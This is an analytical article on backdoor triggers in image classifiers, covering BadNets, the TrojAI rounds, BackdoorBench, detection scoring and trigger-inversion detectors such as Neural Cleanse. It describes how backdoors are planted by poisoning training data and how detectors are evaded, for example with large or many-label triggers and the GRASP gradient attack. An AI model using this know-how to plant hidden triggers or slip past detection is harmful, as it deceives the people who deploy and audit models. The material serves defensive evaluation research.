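# Patch triggers as the default threat in backdoor benchmarks and detection competitions

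## What a patch trigger is and how backdoor detection is scored

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor sorts ordinary pictures about as well as a clean one, so testing it on them does not expose the backdoor. When the trigger is present, the classifier gives the answer the attacker picked. The risk arises because many users pay a cloud service to train a network, or download one that a stranger has trained, and never see the training data. Researchers have proposed many methods for detecting backdoors since 2017, and public competitions have compared them since 2020. The trigger in many of these tests is a patch, which is a small, fixed, visible pattern that replaces the pixels in one region of the image. A common complaint is that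 this choice made detection look easier than it is.

### BadNets and the stop sign

Neural backdoors existed before patch triggers became well known. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) lists a demonstration from 2013, but the best-known example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017).

The first experiments used handwritten digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The single-pixel tests covered all 90 ways of making the network misclassify one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the triggered images.

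Gu and his co-authors then tested US traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images and a network that distinguished stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The three backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

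The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the call for proposals for a US government programme on backdoor detection, later used the yellow square to illustrate the problem. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) used it again to introduce the programme's tests.

One line of arithmetic describes the stamping:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

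Here x is the original image, p is the pattern and m is the mask, a grid of numbers the same size as the image. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. For a patch, the mask is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, so the pattern replaces the image only inside the patch. On a 28-by-28 digit, the one-pixel trigger has a mask with a single 1 and 783 zeros. On the traffic signs, the mask varied from image to image because Gu and colleagues scaled the sticker to each sign and positioned it to match the sign's location. The pattern changed only in size.

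To plant the backdoor, the attacker stamps copies of randomly chosen training images, gives them the label he wants, such as "speed limit", and adds them to the training set. He then trains the network as usual, possibly adjusting the training settings. The network learns its ordinary task from the clean images while also learning to link the sticker with the wrong label. For the digits, the attack worked even when stamped images made up only 10% of the training images. In the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and his co-authors found groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present.

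### Other kinds of trigger

A filter trigger changes the colours of the whole picture, as a photo app does when it adds a sepia tone. TrojAI calls it an Instagram trigger. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* describes it as a more complicated attack than a localised trigger because the change at each point depends on the underlying picture and affects every part of it.

A blended trigger uses the stamping formula with a low mask value across the whole image. At m = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 170. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), blending a random pattern into 115 poisoned training images was enough for the attack to succeed more than 97% of the time.

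A warped trigger bends the picture slightly, so its content shifts but stays recognisable. *WaNet* (2021) introduced a version with a small, smooth warp that people are bad at noticing.

A sample-specific trigger has different pixels in every image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), an encoder hides an attacker-chosen string in each image as faint noise, and the network learns to link the string to the target label.

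A natural-feature trigger is an ordinary object or property, such as a red car or a pair of glasses, that an attacker can plant by changing labels without editing the images. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that runs TrojAI, gives the example of a classifier that sorts soldiers from civilians and treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

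A patch is small, visible and the same every time. The alternatives usually change more than one of these properties. A blended trigger is larger and fainter, and a sample-specific trigger is larger, fainter and variable. So if a detector does worse on sample-specific triggers than on patches, we can't tell from that result alone which property caused the difference.

### Finding poisoned data, judging a model, removing a backdoor

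The term "backdoor defence" covers three different jobs. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) separates defences that work on data from defences that work on models, and divides model defences into detection and mitigation.

To find poisoned data, a defender looks for the stamped examples themselves, either in the training set or among the inputs to a deployed model, and therefore needs access to those examples.

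In model-level detection, the defender judges a finished model. They have the network and perhaps a few clean images, but no training data and no example of the trigger, and must estimate how likely it is that the network has a backdoor. This was the first task TrojAI set. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that TrojAI chose it because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot inspect how they were trained.

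Removing a backdoor means altering the model so that the trigger stops working. Reese and colleagues point out that the repair always lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, even if the model had no backdoor. TrojAI scores a repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success that it eliminates by the share of accuracy that it preserves. If a repair cuts the attack's success from 100% to 20% and lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%, the score is 0.80 × 0.947, or about 0.76.

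Mixing up these jobs leads to bad inferences about triggers. A yellow square is easy to see in a training picture, but the finished network may still be hard to judge. People looking at the pictures may miss a faint warp that leaves a strong mark in the network's weights. *WaNet* describes its backdoor as "imperceptible by both humans and computational defense mechanisms", but a study of human eyesight can support only the claim about humans.

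### What the scores measure

Attack success rate (ASR), which measures the attack rather than the detector, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If a model classifies 188 of 200 stamped stop signs as speed limit signs, the ASR is 94%. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, pair ASR with two checks on clean images, one over the whole test set and one over the classes that the attacker targeted. Competitions can also use ASR as an entry condition. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge required an ASR above 97% when it asked contestants to build backdoors that evade detection. Without such a rule, a contestant could evade detection by planting a backdoor that barely works.

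Detectors need a different kind of score. Suppose detectors A and B each examine the same six models, three with a backdoor and three clean, and assign each model a probability of having a backdoor. B's probability is always one tenth of A's.

| Model | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Backdoored | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Backdoored | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.060 |
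| Clean | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| **ROC-AUC** | **0.89** | **0.89** |
| **Cross-entropy** | **0.44** | **1.38** |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Detector A ranks eight of the nine pairs here correctly, which gives 0.89. The exception is the backdoored model at 0.40, which ranks below the clean model at 0.60. Detector B has the same ROC-AUC because dividing every score by ten leaves the order unchanged. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves from 0 to 1, and the area under it equals the same chance. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests for TrojAI, and its *Submission* describes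 this second method.

Cross-entropy measures the accuracy of the stated probabilities themselves. If a detector gives probability p that a model has a backdoor, its penalty is −ln p when the model does have one and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. The score is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. The penalty is 0.105 for a correct answer at 90% confidence, 2.303 for a wrong answer at 90%, and 4.605 for a wrong answer at 99%. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of ln 2, or 0.693, and NIST filled in 0.5 wherever a detector ran out of time. Detector B's score is about twice that of a detector that always answers 0.5, although B ranks the models well.

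TrojAI's first pass mark was a cross-entropy below 0.3465. This threshold follows from the U.S. Army Research Office's goal for every stage, which was to close half the distance between random guessing and perfect performance. With equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, guessing scores ln 2 and a perfect detector scores 0, so the halfway point is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.3466, which NIST truncated to 0.3465. A detector that assigns the same probability q to the right answer for every model scores −ln q, so it needs a q of about 0.71 (1/√2) to reach the mark.

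The penalty for a wrong answer grows with the detector's stated confidence. Over 100 models, a detector that always states 90% confidence can misclassify ten and still pass, while one that always states 99% can misclassify only seven. According to Reese and colleagues, teams soon learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and spent a good deal of time on calibration that did not help separate backdoored models from clean ones. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure for that reason.

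A result can also look good on one measure and fall short on the other. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports scores on 100 models held back for a final check. The team Perspecta passed with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 and a cross-entropy of 0.281. The team trojaicy had a similar ROC-AUC, 0.895, but its cross-entropy of 0.399 was too high to pass. With only 100 models, the distinction between passing and failing is uncertain here, since trojaicy missed the mark by 0.05 and NIST gave its score a 95% confidence interval of 0.12.

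The pass mark also depends on the share of models that have a backdoor. If only 2 in 100 do, a detector that gives every model a probability of 0.02 already scores a cross-entropy of 0.098, and the halfway goal becomes 0.049. A score of 0.3 would be respectable in the balanced test, but here it is much worse than giving every model the same probability of 0.02.

Neither measure shows which triggers a detector missed. Suppose 90% of the backdoors in a test set use patches and 10% use filters, and a detector ranks every patch model above every clean one but can only guess about the filter models. Its ROC-AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which looks nearly perfect even though the detector fails completely on filters.

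### Four claims in one complaint

The complaint about patches runs together four claims that need different evidence.

1. **Patches were the most common test trigger.** This is a matter of counting. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. A count of research papers does not settle what the competitions used, however, and recent work can be broader: *DeBackdoor* (2025) covers eight kinds of attack, including filters, warps and natural features.

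2. **Patches are easier to detect than other triggers.** *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls blended and invisible triggers "a substantially harder problem" than patches. The clean test would run one detector on models that differ only in their trigger, with a similar ASR for each.

3. **Detectors tuned on patches fail on other triggers.** Karra and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was unclear whether detection carries over from one trigger to another. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* goes further and attributes the success of earlier defences mostly to the trigger being the same in every image. Such failures would not prove that patches are easy, since a detector tuned on filters might do just as badly on patches.

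4. **Progress on hidden behaviour in general was therefore overstated.** This concerns what people concluded from the scores as much as the scores themselves. NIST's *Results* warns that the leaderboard figures "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality", and Mazeika and colleagues wrote that experiments had not settled whether trojans are easy or hard to detect. Patches could have dominated every test without any overstatement, so long as readers took the scores as results about patches.

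## Which triggers the benchmarks and competitions contained

Counting triggers can settle the first of the four claims, that patches were the most common test trigger. TrojAI's collection is the largest, and enough information is public about most of its image rounds to calculate the share of patches in each.

### TrojAI from 2019 to 2026

IARPA presented TrojAI to possible contractors in February 2019, issued the call for proposals that May and began the programme in 2020. Majurski and colleagues describe it as a collaboration between IARPA, NIST and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors, and a separate group of evaluators built the models used to test them. Outsiders could also enter the public leaderboard. An extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI system and the repair of backdoored models. The final report was published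 in January 2026.

The evaluators kept the test models secret while a round was open. Each team packed its detector into a software container, and NIST ran the container on its own machines without internet access. Reese and colleagues explain that teams could have solved the cases by hand if they had received the test models, when the aim was an automatic detector.

Across the programme, the evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. About a third of all the models, 6,479, belong to the five rounds in which teams had to detect backdoors in image classifiers, and the complaint about patches applies mainly to these. Another 6,882 do older language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The rest include malware detectors, game-playing agents, object detectors and 194 large language models.

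For the early image rounds, the evaluators made each training picture by pasting an invented traffic sign onto a photograph of a road, and then poisoned some of the pictures. Many of the backdoors worked on only one class of sign. To teach a model that restriction, the evaluators also put the trigger on signs of other classes and left those labels correct. Without these examples, a model might learn to label any sign with a red triangle "class 5".

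### The five image rounds

The table gives the number of models in each round and the split between polygon and filter triggers. The splits for Rounds 2 to 4 come from *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which used the public training sets to test a method for reducing false alarms. NIST drew its secret test models from the same distribution as the training models, so the mix on the leaderboard should have been similar.

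| Round | Date in dataset name | Training / test / holdout models | Triggers per backdoored model | Backdoored training models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | 1 | All polygon |
| 2 | August 2020 | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | 1 | 276 polygon, 276 filter |
| 3 | December 2020 | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | 1 | 252 polygon, 252 filter |
| 4 | February 2021 | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | 1 or 2 | 143 polygon, 361 filter |
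| 11 | September 2022 | 288 / 216 / 216 | 1, 2 or 4 | Both types, split not stated |

**Round 1** fits the complaint exactly. According to NIST's description of the round, *image-classification-jun2020*, every trigger was a single-colour polygon with 3 to 12 sides, placed on the sign and covering about 6% or 20% of it, give or take four percentage points. The evaluators aimed to poison about 10% or 50% of the target class's images. A software bug left four training models and two test models labelled as backdoored when they contained no trigger. The test set had only about 50 backdoored models, so two mislabelled ones are a noticeable share.

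Round 2 added filters as triggers, only months after the first round. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists trigger type as one of three factors in a designed experiment, with polygons and filters as its two levels, so half the backdoored models had a trigger that changed the whole image. The other two factors were the number of classes a model distinguished and the number the attacker targeted.

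Liu and colleagues measured the 276 polygons in the Round 2 training set and found that they ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, or about 0.2% to 6.4% of a 224-by-224 image. NIST's documentation gives their size as 2% to 25% of the image area, but those percentages most likely refer to the sign, as they did in Round 1.

The filter triggers, though used in half the models, also varied much less than the polygons. A polygon could be any mixture of red, green and blue and any size in the range, while the filters came from a list of five (Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster), so a detector could try them all. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies each of the five filters to the clean example images of each class and checks whether most of the images move to the same wrong class. This works only if the defender knows the list, and a real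 attacker would have no reason to stick to it. A good score on the filter half is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find whole-image triggers in general.

The polygons also varied less than their descriptions imply. When the same researchers changed only a trigger's shape, the backdoor still fired on 80% to 100% of the images, and a plain square usually worked in place of the true polygon. The range of 3 to 12 sides therefore made detection little harder. Colour and size mattered much more, since getting either wrong could stop the backdoor from firing at all.

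**Round 3** kept Round 2's triggers, split evenly between polygons and filters. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the design differed only in adding adversarial training, in which a model also learns from images altered slightly to fool it. Many clean models in Round 2 had weaknesses that looked like backdoors, and according to Liu and colleagues, IARPA introduced adversarial training to suppress them.

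Round 4 most clearly contradicts the complaint. *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced "subtler triggers", models with more than one trigger, and triggers that fired only under certain conditions. For example, a polygon might work on one part of the sign but not elsewhere. Teams also got fewer clean images, two to five per class instead of the previous 10 to 20. Liu and colleagues count 143 of the 504 backdoored training models, or 28%, as polygon models. Their two counts add up to exactly 504, so any model with one trigger of each kind must have been counted under only one, which makes the 28% approximate. The size of the full training set is also uncertain by one model, since NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020) lists 1,008 models and the final report lists 1,007.

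**Round 11** came a year and a half later and took the conditions further. NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* describes three:

- A spatial condition requires the polygon to be on a particular part of the sign.
- A spectral condition requires the right colour, or for a filter trigger the right filter.
- A texture condition requires the right surface pattern on the trigger.

With a spatial condition, the same polygon could make a model misclassify one class of sign as different classes, depending on the polygon's position. The round also had many more decoys, which NIST calls spurious triggers. These leave the label unchanged and appear either in an invalid arrangement or in the training images of a clean model. A detector that only checks whether a model was trained on images with coloured polygons will therefore flag clean models as well. Some models in this round could distinguish about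 130 classes, compared with five in Round 1.

NIST recorded the triggers of every Round 11 model in a metadata file, but its description of the round does not give totals by type. Reese and colleagues mention "localized Instagram triggers", so some filters in this round covered only part of the image. This makes the distinction between filter and polygon triggers less clear, because a sepia square on a sign has a position and an edge, as a polygon does.

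From Round 4 on, the evaluators added difficulty by using more filters and making the polygons harder to set off. A red polygon that works only in the bottom left corner of one class of sign is still a patch, because it is a small, fixed, visible pattern, but it is a much harder target than the yellow square in BadNets.

These changes also make it risky to compare rounds. Between Rounds 1 and 2, the evaluators increased the number of network architectures from three to 22 and the number of classes from five to as many as 25, and they began using filters as well as polygons as triggers. If detectors did worse in Round 2, any of these changes could be the reason.

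### TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench

Unlike TrojAI, which released finished models and kept the answers secret, academic toolkits provide code for many published attacks and defences so that researchers can run them against each other under the same conditions.

The best documented benchmark is *BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, which first appeared in 2022 with eight attacks and nine defences. In their second paper, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) expanded it to 20 attacks and 32 defences. They classify every attack by whether its trigger is visible, whether it covers a local patch or the whole image, and whether it is the same in every image. These three properties give the following groups.

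| Trigger | In the 2022 version | Added by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed, visible patch** | BadNets, LC | Blind, TrojanNN, TaCT, BELT |
| Visible patch that differs from image to image | Input-aware | None |
| Faint whole-image change, same trigger each time | Blended, SIG, LF | CTRL, FTrojan, ReFool, Adap-Blend |
| Faint whole-image change that differs from image to image | SSBA, WaNet | BppAttack, LIRA, PoisonInk |
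| Visible whole-image change | None | Marksman |

Two of the eight attacks in the 2022 version used a patch in the strict sense, as did six of the 20 in the 2024 version. The Input-aware attack is a borderline case. Its trigger is visible and local, but the pattern changes with the picture, so a detector that looks for one fixed pattern may miss it. Including it raises the counts to three of eight and seven of 20. Patches are still a minority, and the 2024 version has just as many attacks that make faint, repeated changes to the whole image.

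The 2022 evaluation ran each of the eight attacks against nine defences and with no defence, at five poisoning rates, on five network architectures and four datasets. That makes 8 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 8,000 runs, or 1,000 for each attack, including BadNets.

Of the nine defences in the first version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues list only one, Neural Cleanse, as deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The others find poisoned data, repair the model or prevent the backdoor from forming during training. The benchmark's broad list of attacks shows that the field had tests beyond patches by 2022, but most of them did not test model-level detection.

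TrojanZoo is an older toolkit of the same kind. Wu and colleagues count eight attacks and 14 defences in it, and note that its developers studied how a trigger's size and transparency affect the attack. Size and transparency are natural settings for a pattern stamped or blended onto an image, but they do not show how many of the eight attacks use a patch by default, so TrojanZoo has no verdict below.

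*Odyssey* (2020) introduced a third collection, Odysseus, which is closer to TrojAI's design because it consists of finished models for testing detectors. It contains more than 3,400 clean and backdoored models and uses 47 trigger patterns, most of them local and covering only 1% to 3% of the image.

### Were patches the most common trigger?

| Test suite | Share that used patches | Most common trigger? |
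|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 1 | 100% | Yes |
| TrojAI Rounds 2 and 3 | 50% | Tied with filters |
| TrojAI Round 4 | About 28% | No |
| TrojAI Round 11 | Not stated | Open |
| Odysseus | Apparently most | Probably |
| TrojanZoo | Not stated | Open |
| BackdoorBench, 2022 | 2 of 8 attacks | No |
| BackdoorBench, 2024 | 6 of 20 attacks | No |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | Altered patches among the triggers | Open |

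The training sets of TrojAI's first four rounds contain about 1,170 models with polygon triggers and 889 with filter triggers, so patches make up 57% of the total. Without Round 1, the share is 43%. Patches were therefore the default trigger in TrojAI's image rounds only for the first few months.

It holds better for research papers, as the *SoK* survey found, partly because researchers can use only the patch half of a mixed benchmark. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) compared its detector with earlier ones on TrojAI models from all four rounds, but left out every model with a filter trigger because some of the earlier detectors could not handle filters. Liu and colleagues did the same when they combined their method with Neural Cleanse. Both papers also reported leaderboard results that covered filters, but their comparisons between detectors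 used only patch models, even though the benchmark also contained hundreds of filter models.

Choices like these persist because people reuse the models. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, a 2025 detection paper, still used TrojAI as one of its harder tests and described TrojAI's triggers as pixel patterns and Instagram filters.

TrojAI's text rounds used local triggers even more than its image rounds did. Reese and colleagues compare the words and short phrases inserted into a text to polygons on an image. They say the programme never tried a textual counterpart to the image filter, which might be a change of style throughout the passage. There were more of these text models than image classifiers. The programme did use a non-local trigger in some reinforcement-learning models, where it rescaled or shifted all the numbers in the agent's view at once as the agent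 crossed a grid of lava.

### Why test designers liked patches

Making a test set takes a lot of computing time, so a trigger that takes little effort to produce is attractive. Reese and colleagues put the training time for one image classifier at five to ten hours on an A100, a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, the 1,392 models of Round 2 would need about 7,000 to 14,000 hours. A short program can generate a new polygon for each model by randomly picking its number of sides and colour. A natural-feature trigger is far more work because someone has to find or take hundreds of pictures containing the chosen object.

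Harder triggers may also leave more models unused. The evaluators had 867 unused models from Round 3 and 1,835 from Round 4, the first round with conditional triggers, although they released almost the same number in each round. Some of the unused models had missed the accuracy requirement and others were surplus, so the difference is only weak evidence of this.

Patches also suit designed experiments. NIST wanted to learn what makes a backdoor hard to detect by changing one property at a time and recording the effect. A program can set a polygon's size, position, colour and shape independently. In Round 1, the evaluators could compare polygons covering 20% of the sign with those covering 6%, and they found no clear difference in how easy they were to detect. A sepia tone covers the whole picture, so its size can't be varied in this way. For the same reason, NIST's spatial condition in Round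 11 applied only to polygons.

With a patch, the designer also knows exactly which pixels belong to the trigger. The Round 2 files include a picture of the trigger's mask for polygon models but nothing equivalent for filter models. A researcher can use the mask to check whether a detector found the real trigger or reached the right answer by luck. Suppose the true patch has 100 pixels and a detector reconstructs a patch of 120 pixels, 80 of which coincide with the true one. The two patches together cover 140 pixels, so the overlap is 80/140, or 57%. A filter changes every pixel, so measuring overlap would be pointless. TrojAI's leaderboard did not measure overlap and scored only the probability that each detector gave.

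The last reason to use patches is that anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign. NIST compares its polygons to a Post-it note on a sign, which is what the BadNets photograph shows. To apply a filter trigger, an attacker would have to alter the picture after the camera took it or put coloured glass in front of the lens. A patch is therefore the more believable threat in a test about road signs. That argument is much weaker for models that process uploaded photographs, where applying a filter takes one tap.

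None of these reasons depends on patches being easy to detect, so careful designers would have chosen patches even if they were the hardest triggers to detect.

### How the mix changes a score

The choice still affects the result. Take an imaginary detector that gives the right answer for 95% of models with patch triggers and 60% of models with any other trigger. If s is the share of patches among the backdoored models, the detector catches

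0.95·s + 0.60·(1 − s) = 0.60 + 0.35·s

of them. Every ten percentage points of patches add 3.5 points to the score, without any change to the detector.

| Share of patches | Backdoored models caught | Overall accuracy if half the test is clean models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Half | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| One eighth | 64.4% | 77.2% |

The first row matches the trigger mix in TrojAI's Round 1, and the second matches Rounds 2 and 3. BadNets alone has a weight of one eighth in the first BackdoorBench. The same detector would catch about 70% on the Round 4 mix.

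The last column assumes that the detector correctly clears 90% of clean models. Clean models have no trigger, so the detector's accuracy on them does not depend on the mix of triggers. Adding as many clean models as backdoored ones therefore halves the gap between the top and bottom rows, from about 31 points to about 15. This means overall accuracy on a balanced test like TrojAI's understates how much a detector's performance depends on the type of trigger.

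Adding filters makes a test broader, but whether it makes the test harder depends on the detector. A detector that caught 60% of patch models and 95% of the others would score 60% on the Round 1 mix and 77.5% on the Round 2 mix.

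## Why many detectors look for something small and fixed

A defender who has a finished model but no example of the trigger must guess what triggers are like. The most influential guess is that a trigger is small and looks the same in every image, so many detectors favour patches. In trigger inversion, the defender uses this guess to search for an input change that would act as a trigger, then judges the model by what the search finds.

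### Neural Cleanse step by step

The best-known method of this kind is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). Researchers still use it as a test, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors in vision encoders.

Suppose a defender wants to alter pictures of all other traffic signs so that a clean network labels them "speed limit". The alteration has to be large, because the signs look quite different. If the network has a backdoor for that label, a small sticker is enough. The smallest alteration that works on every image is then at most as large as the attacker's trigger, while for labels without a backdoor it should be much larger. The defender can therefore look for a label that needs an unusually small alteration, without having to recover the exact trigger.

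1. The defender picks a label y and searches for one mask m and one pattern p that send clean images to y while keeping the mask small.
2. The defender repeats the search for every other label.
3. The defender compares the mask sizes and flags any label whose mask is abnormally small.

The search in step 1 looks for the m and p that minimise

ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·p)) + λ·|m|

The expression in the inner brackets is the stamping formula for a patch. The network's output for the stamped image is f(…), and ℓ is the cross-entropy between that output and the label y, which is low when the network predicts y. The last term, |m|, is the sum of the mask values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels. λ is the weight on each pixel. With λ = 0.01, a 16-pixel mask with a cross-entropy of 0.05 gives a total of 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21, while a 200-pixel mask with a cross-entropy of 0.01 gives 2.01.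 Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the result sent more than 99% of the clean images to the chosen label.

The formula uses one mask and one pattern for all the images, so it describes only fixed triggers, and the penalty on |m| favours small ones. On a 32-by-32 image, a 4-by-4 patch has a mask size of 16. A blended trigger with a mask value of 0.2 everywhere has a size of about 205, although people may find the blended trigger harder to see. The formula fits a sepia tone even less well, because sepia computes each pixel's new colour from the old red, green and blue values together, and no single pattern can reproduce that.

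For step 3, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. This is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median, and one extreme value barely affects it. Each label gets an anomaly index:

index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. A label counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

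For example, in a network with ten labels, the search might find mask sizes of 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74 for the nine clean labels, and 9 for a label with a patch backdoor. The median size is 65. The distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9 and 56, so the MAD is 5. The patched label has an index of 56 / 7.41, about 7.6, so the defender flags the model.

Now suppose the backdoor is a whole-image filter and the smallest mask the search can find for its label is 55. The median and the MAD stay the same, so the index is 10 / 7.41, or about 1.3, and the model passes. Although the filter may work on every image and 55 is the smallest of the ten masks, it isn't small enough to be flagged. In this example, the test misses any backdoor whose mask is above about 50.

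The cut-off of 2 is also less reliable than it seems. Wang and colleagues say that a label above it has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier, assuming a normal distribution. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) restates this as a probability of more than 95% that the model has a backdoor, which doesn't follow. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels would have masks small enough to be flagged by chance, so a clean network with ten labels would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, and one with 1,283 labels would have about 29 false alarms. Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 23 labels in a backdoored face-recognition network with that many labels but none in its clean counterpart, so real mask sizes don't follow the normal curve closely.

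### Where the guess fails, even for patches

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks whose triggers covered about 1% or 7% of the image. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. They then enlarged a white square on 32-by-32 pictures of German traffic signs. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, its mask could no longer be distinguished from those of the clean labels. The limit was 39% of the image for the face-recognition network, but only 18% for handwritten digits, which have ten labels. Clean labels generally have larger masks in networks with more labels, so a backdoor with a larger trigger can still be detected.

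Small patches can also evade detection. If an attacker plants a separate patch for each of many labels, small masks are no longer unusual. On the traffic signs, the comparison failed once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors, even though the search still recovered the correct triggers. Detecting a patch that works on only one class of image requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, which for 43 labels means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

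However, a large trigger doesn't always need a large mask. One of the six networks had a square trigger of 3,481 pixels, but the search found a mask of size 311, in a different part of the image, that set off the same backdoor. The network had evidently learned to respond to more than the attacker's exact square. A filter backdoor may also have a small substitute trigger, so the 55 in the example is possible but not mathematically necessary. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* reports that a polygon could set off the backdoor in some of TrojAI's filter models, but no filter could do so in a polygon model. A search for patches will therefore catch some filter backdoors by accident.

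The search can also go wrong. It uses gradients to compute how a slight change to each mask value would alter the total loss, then moves in the direction that lowers it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that this can end in a local minimum, a mask that no slight change improves although a much better one exists elsewhere, and the search then misses the kind of patch it was designed to find. It can also find a nearly perfect trigger for a label that has no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one reconstructed trigger looked like an actual aeroplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable classification. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called GRASP that targets the search's dependence on gradients by changing how the network responds to inputs close to the triggered ones, so that a gradient search no longer leads to the trigger.

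A benchmark of small patches tests the basic version of Neural Cleanse on triggers that suit its search formula. Success on this benchmark is weak evidence that a detector can find other triggers, though failure would count heavily against the detector.

### Widening the search

Later methods changed different parts of the guess. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) raises the activation of one neuron by varying amounts and checks whether some label becomes much more likely regardless of the input. If so, ABS tries to construct a trigger that activates the neuron. That trigger could in principle cover the whole image, as long as a single neuron responds strongly to it, so ABS assumes that the backdoor is small in the network instead of in the image. The drawback is that wide layers have many neurons to test, and each needs a careful choice of how far to raise it.

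K-Arm mostly made the old search faster. Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per label on the face-recognition network, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. K-Arm works on one label at a time and prioritises labels whose masks are already small or are shrinking fast. It also picks some labels at random so that it returns to neglected ones. This matters because in one TrojAI model the backdoored label had a larger mask than many clean ones until the fifth round of optimisation. Reese and colleagues put the reduction in scanning time at 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. But K-Arm still minimises the size of the mask, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, note that K-Arm was designed for triggers below a set maximum size.

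TopoTrigger, by the research institute SRI and its partners, also considers the mask's shape. Neural Cleanse treats a hundred scattered pixels and a solid block of a hundred pixels alike because their masks are the same size. TopoTrigger penalises a mask for each separate piece, so it favours the block. It also produces several different candidates for each model and passes their shape, colour and effect on the labels to a trained classifier, which makes the final decision. This makes mask size less decisive, but it ties the search more closely to patches, since a filter has no separate pieces to count.

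Other teams kept the patch search and added a search for filters. *TAD* (Zhang, Chen and Koushanfar, 2021) approximates every polygon by a square in the centre of the image and tries random colours at a range of sizes. It can ignore position because the correct trigger worked wherever it was placed in the image. If no square activates a backdoor, *TAD* tries TrojAI's five known filters, which takes only 125 filtered batches of images for a model with 25 classes. Fitting the search to the benchmark's triggers keeps the average time to 7.1 minutes per model.

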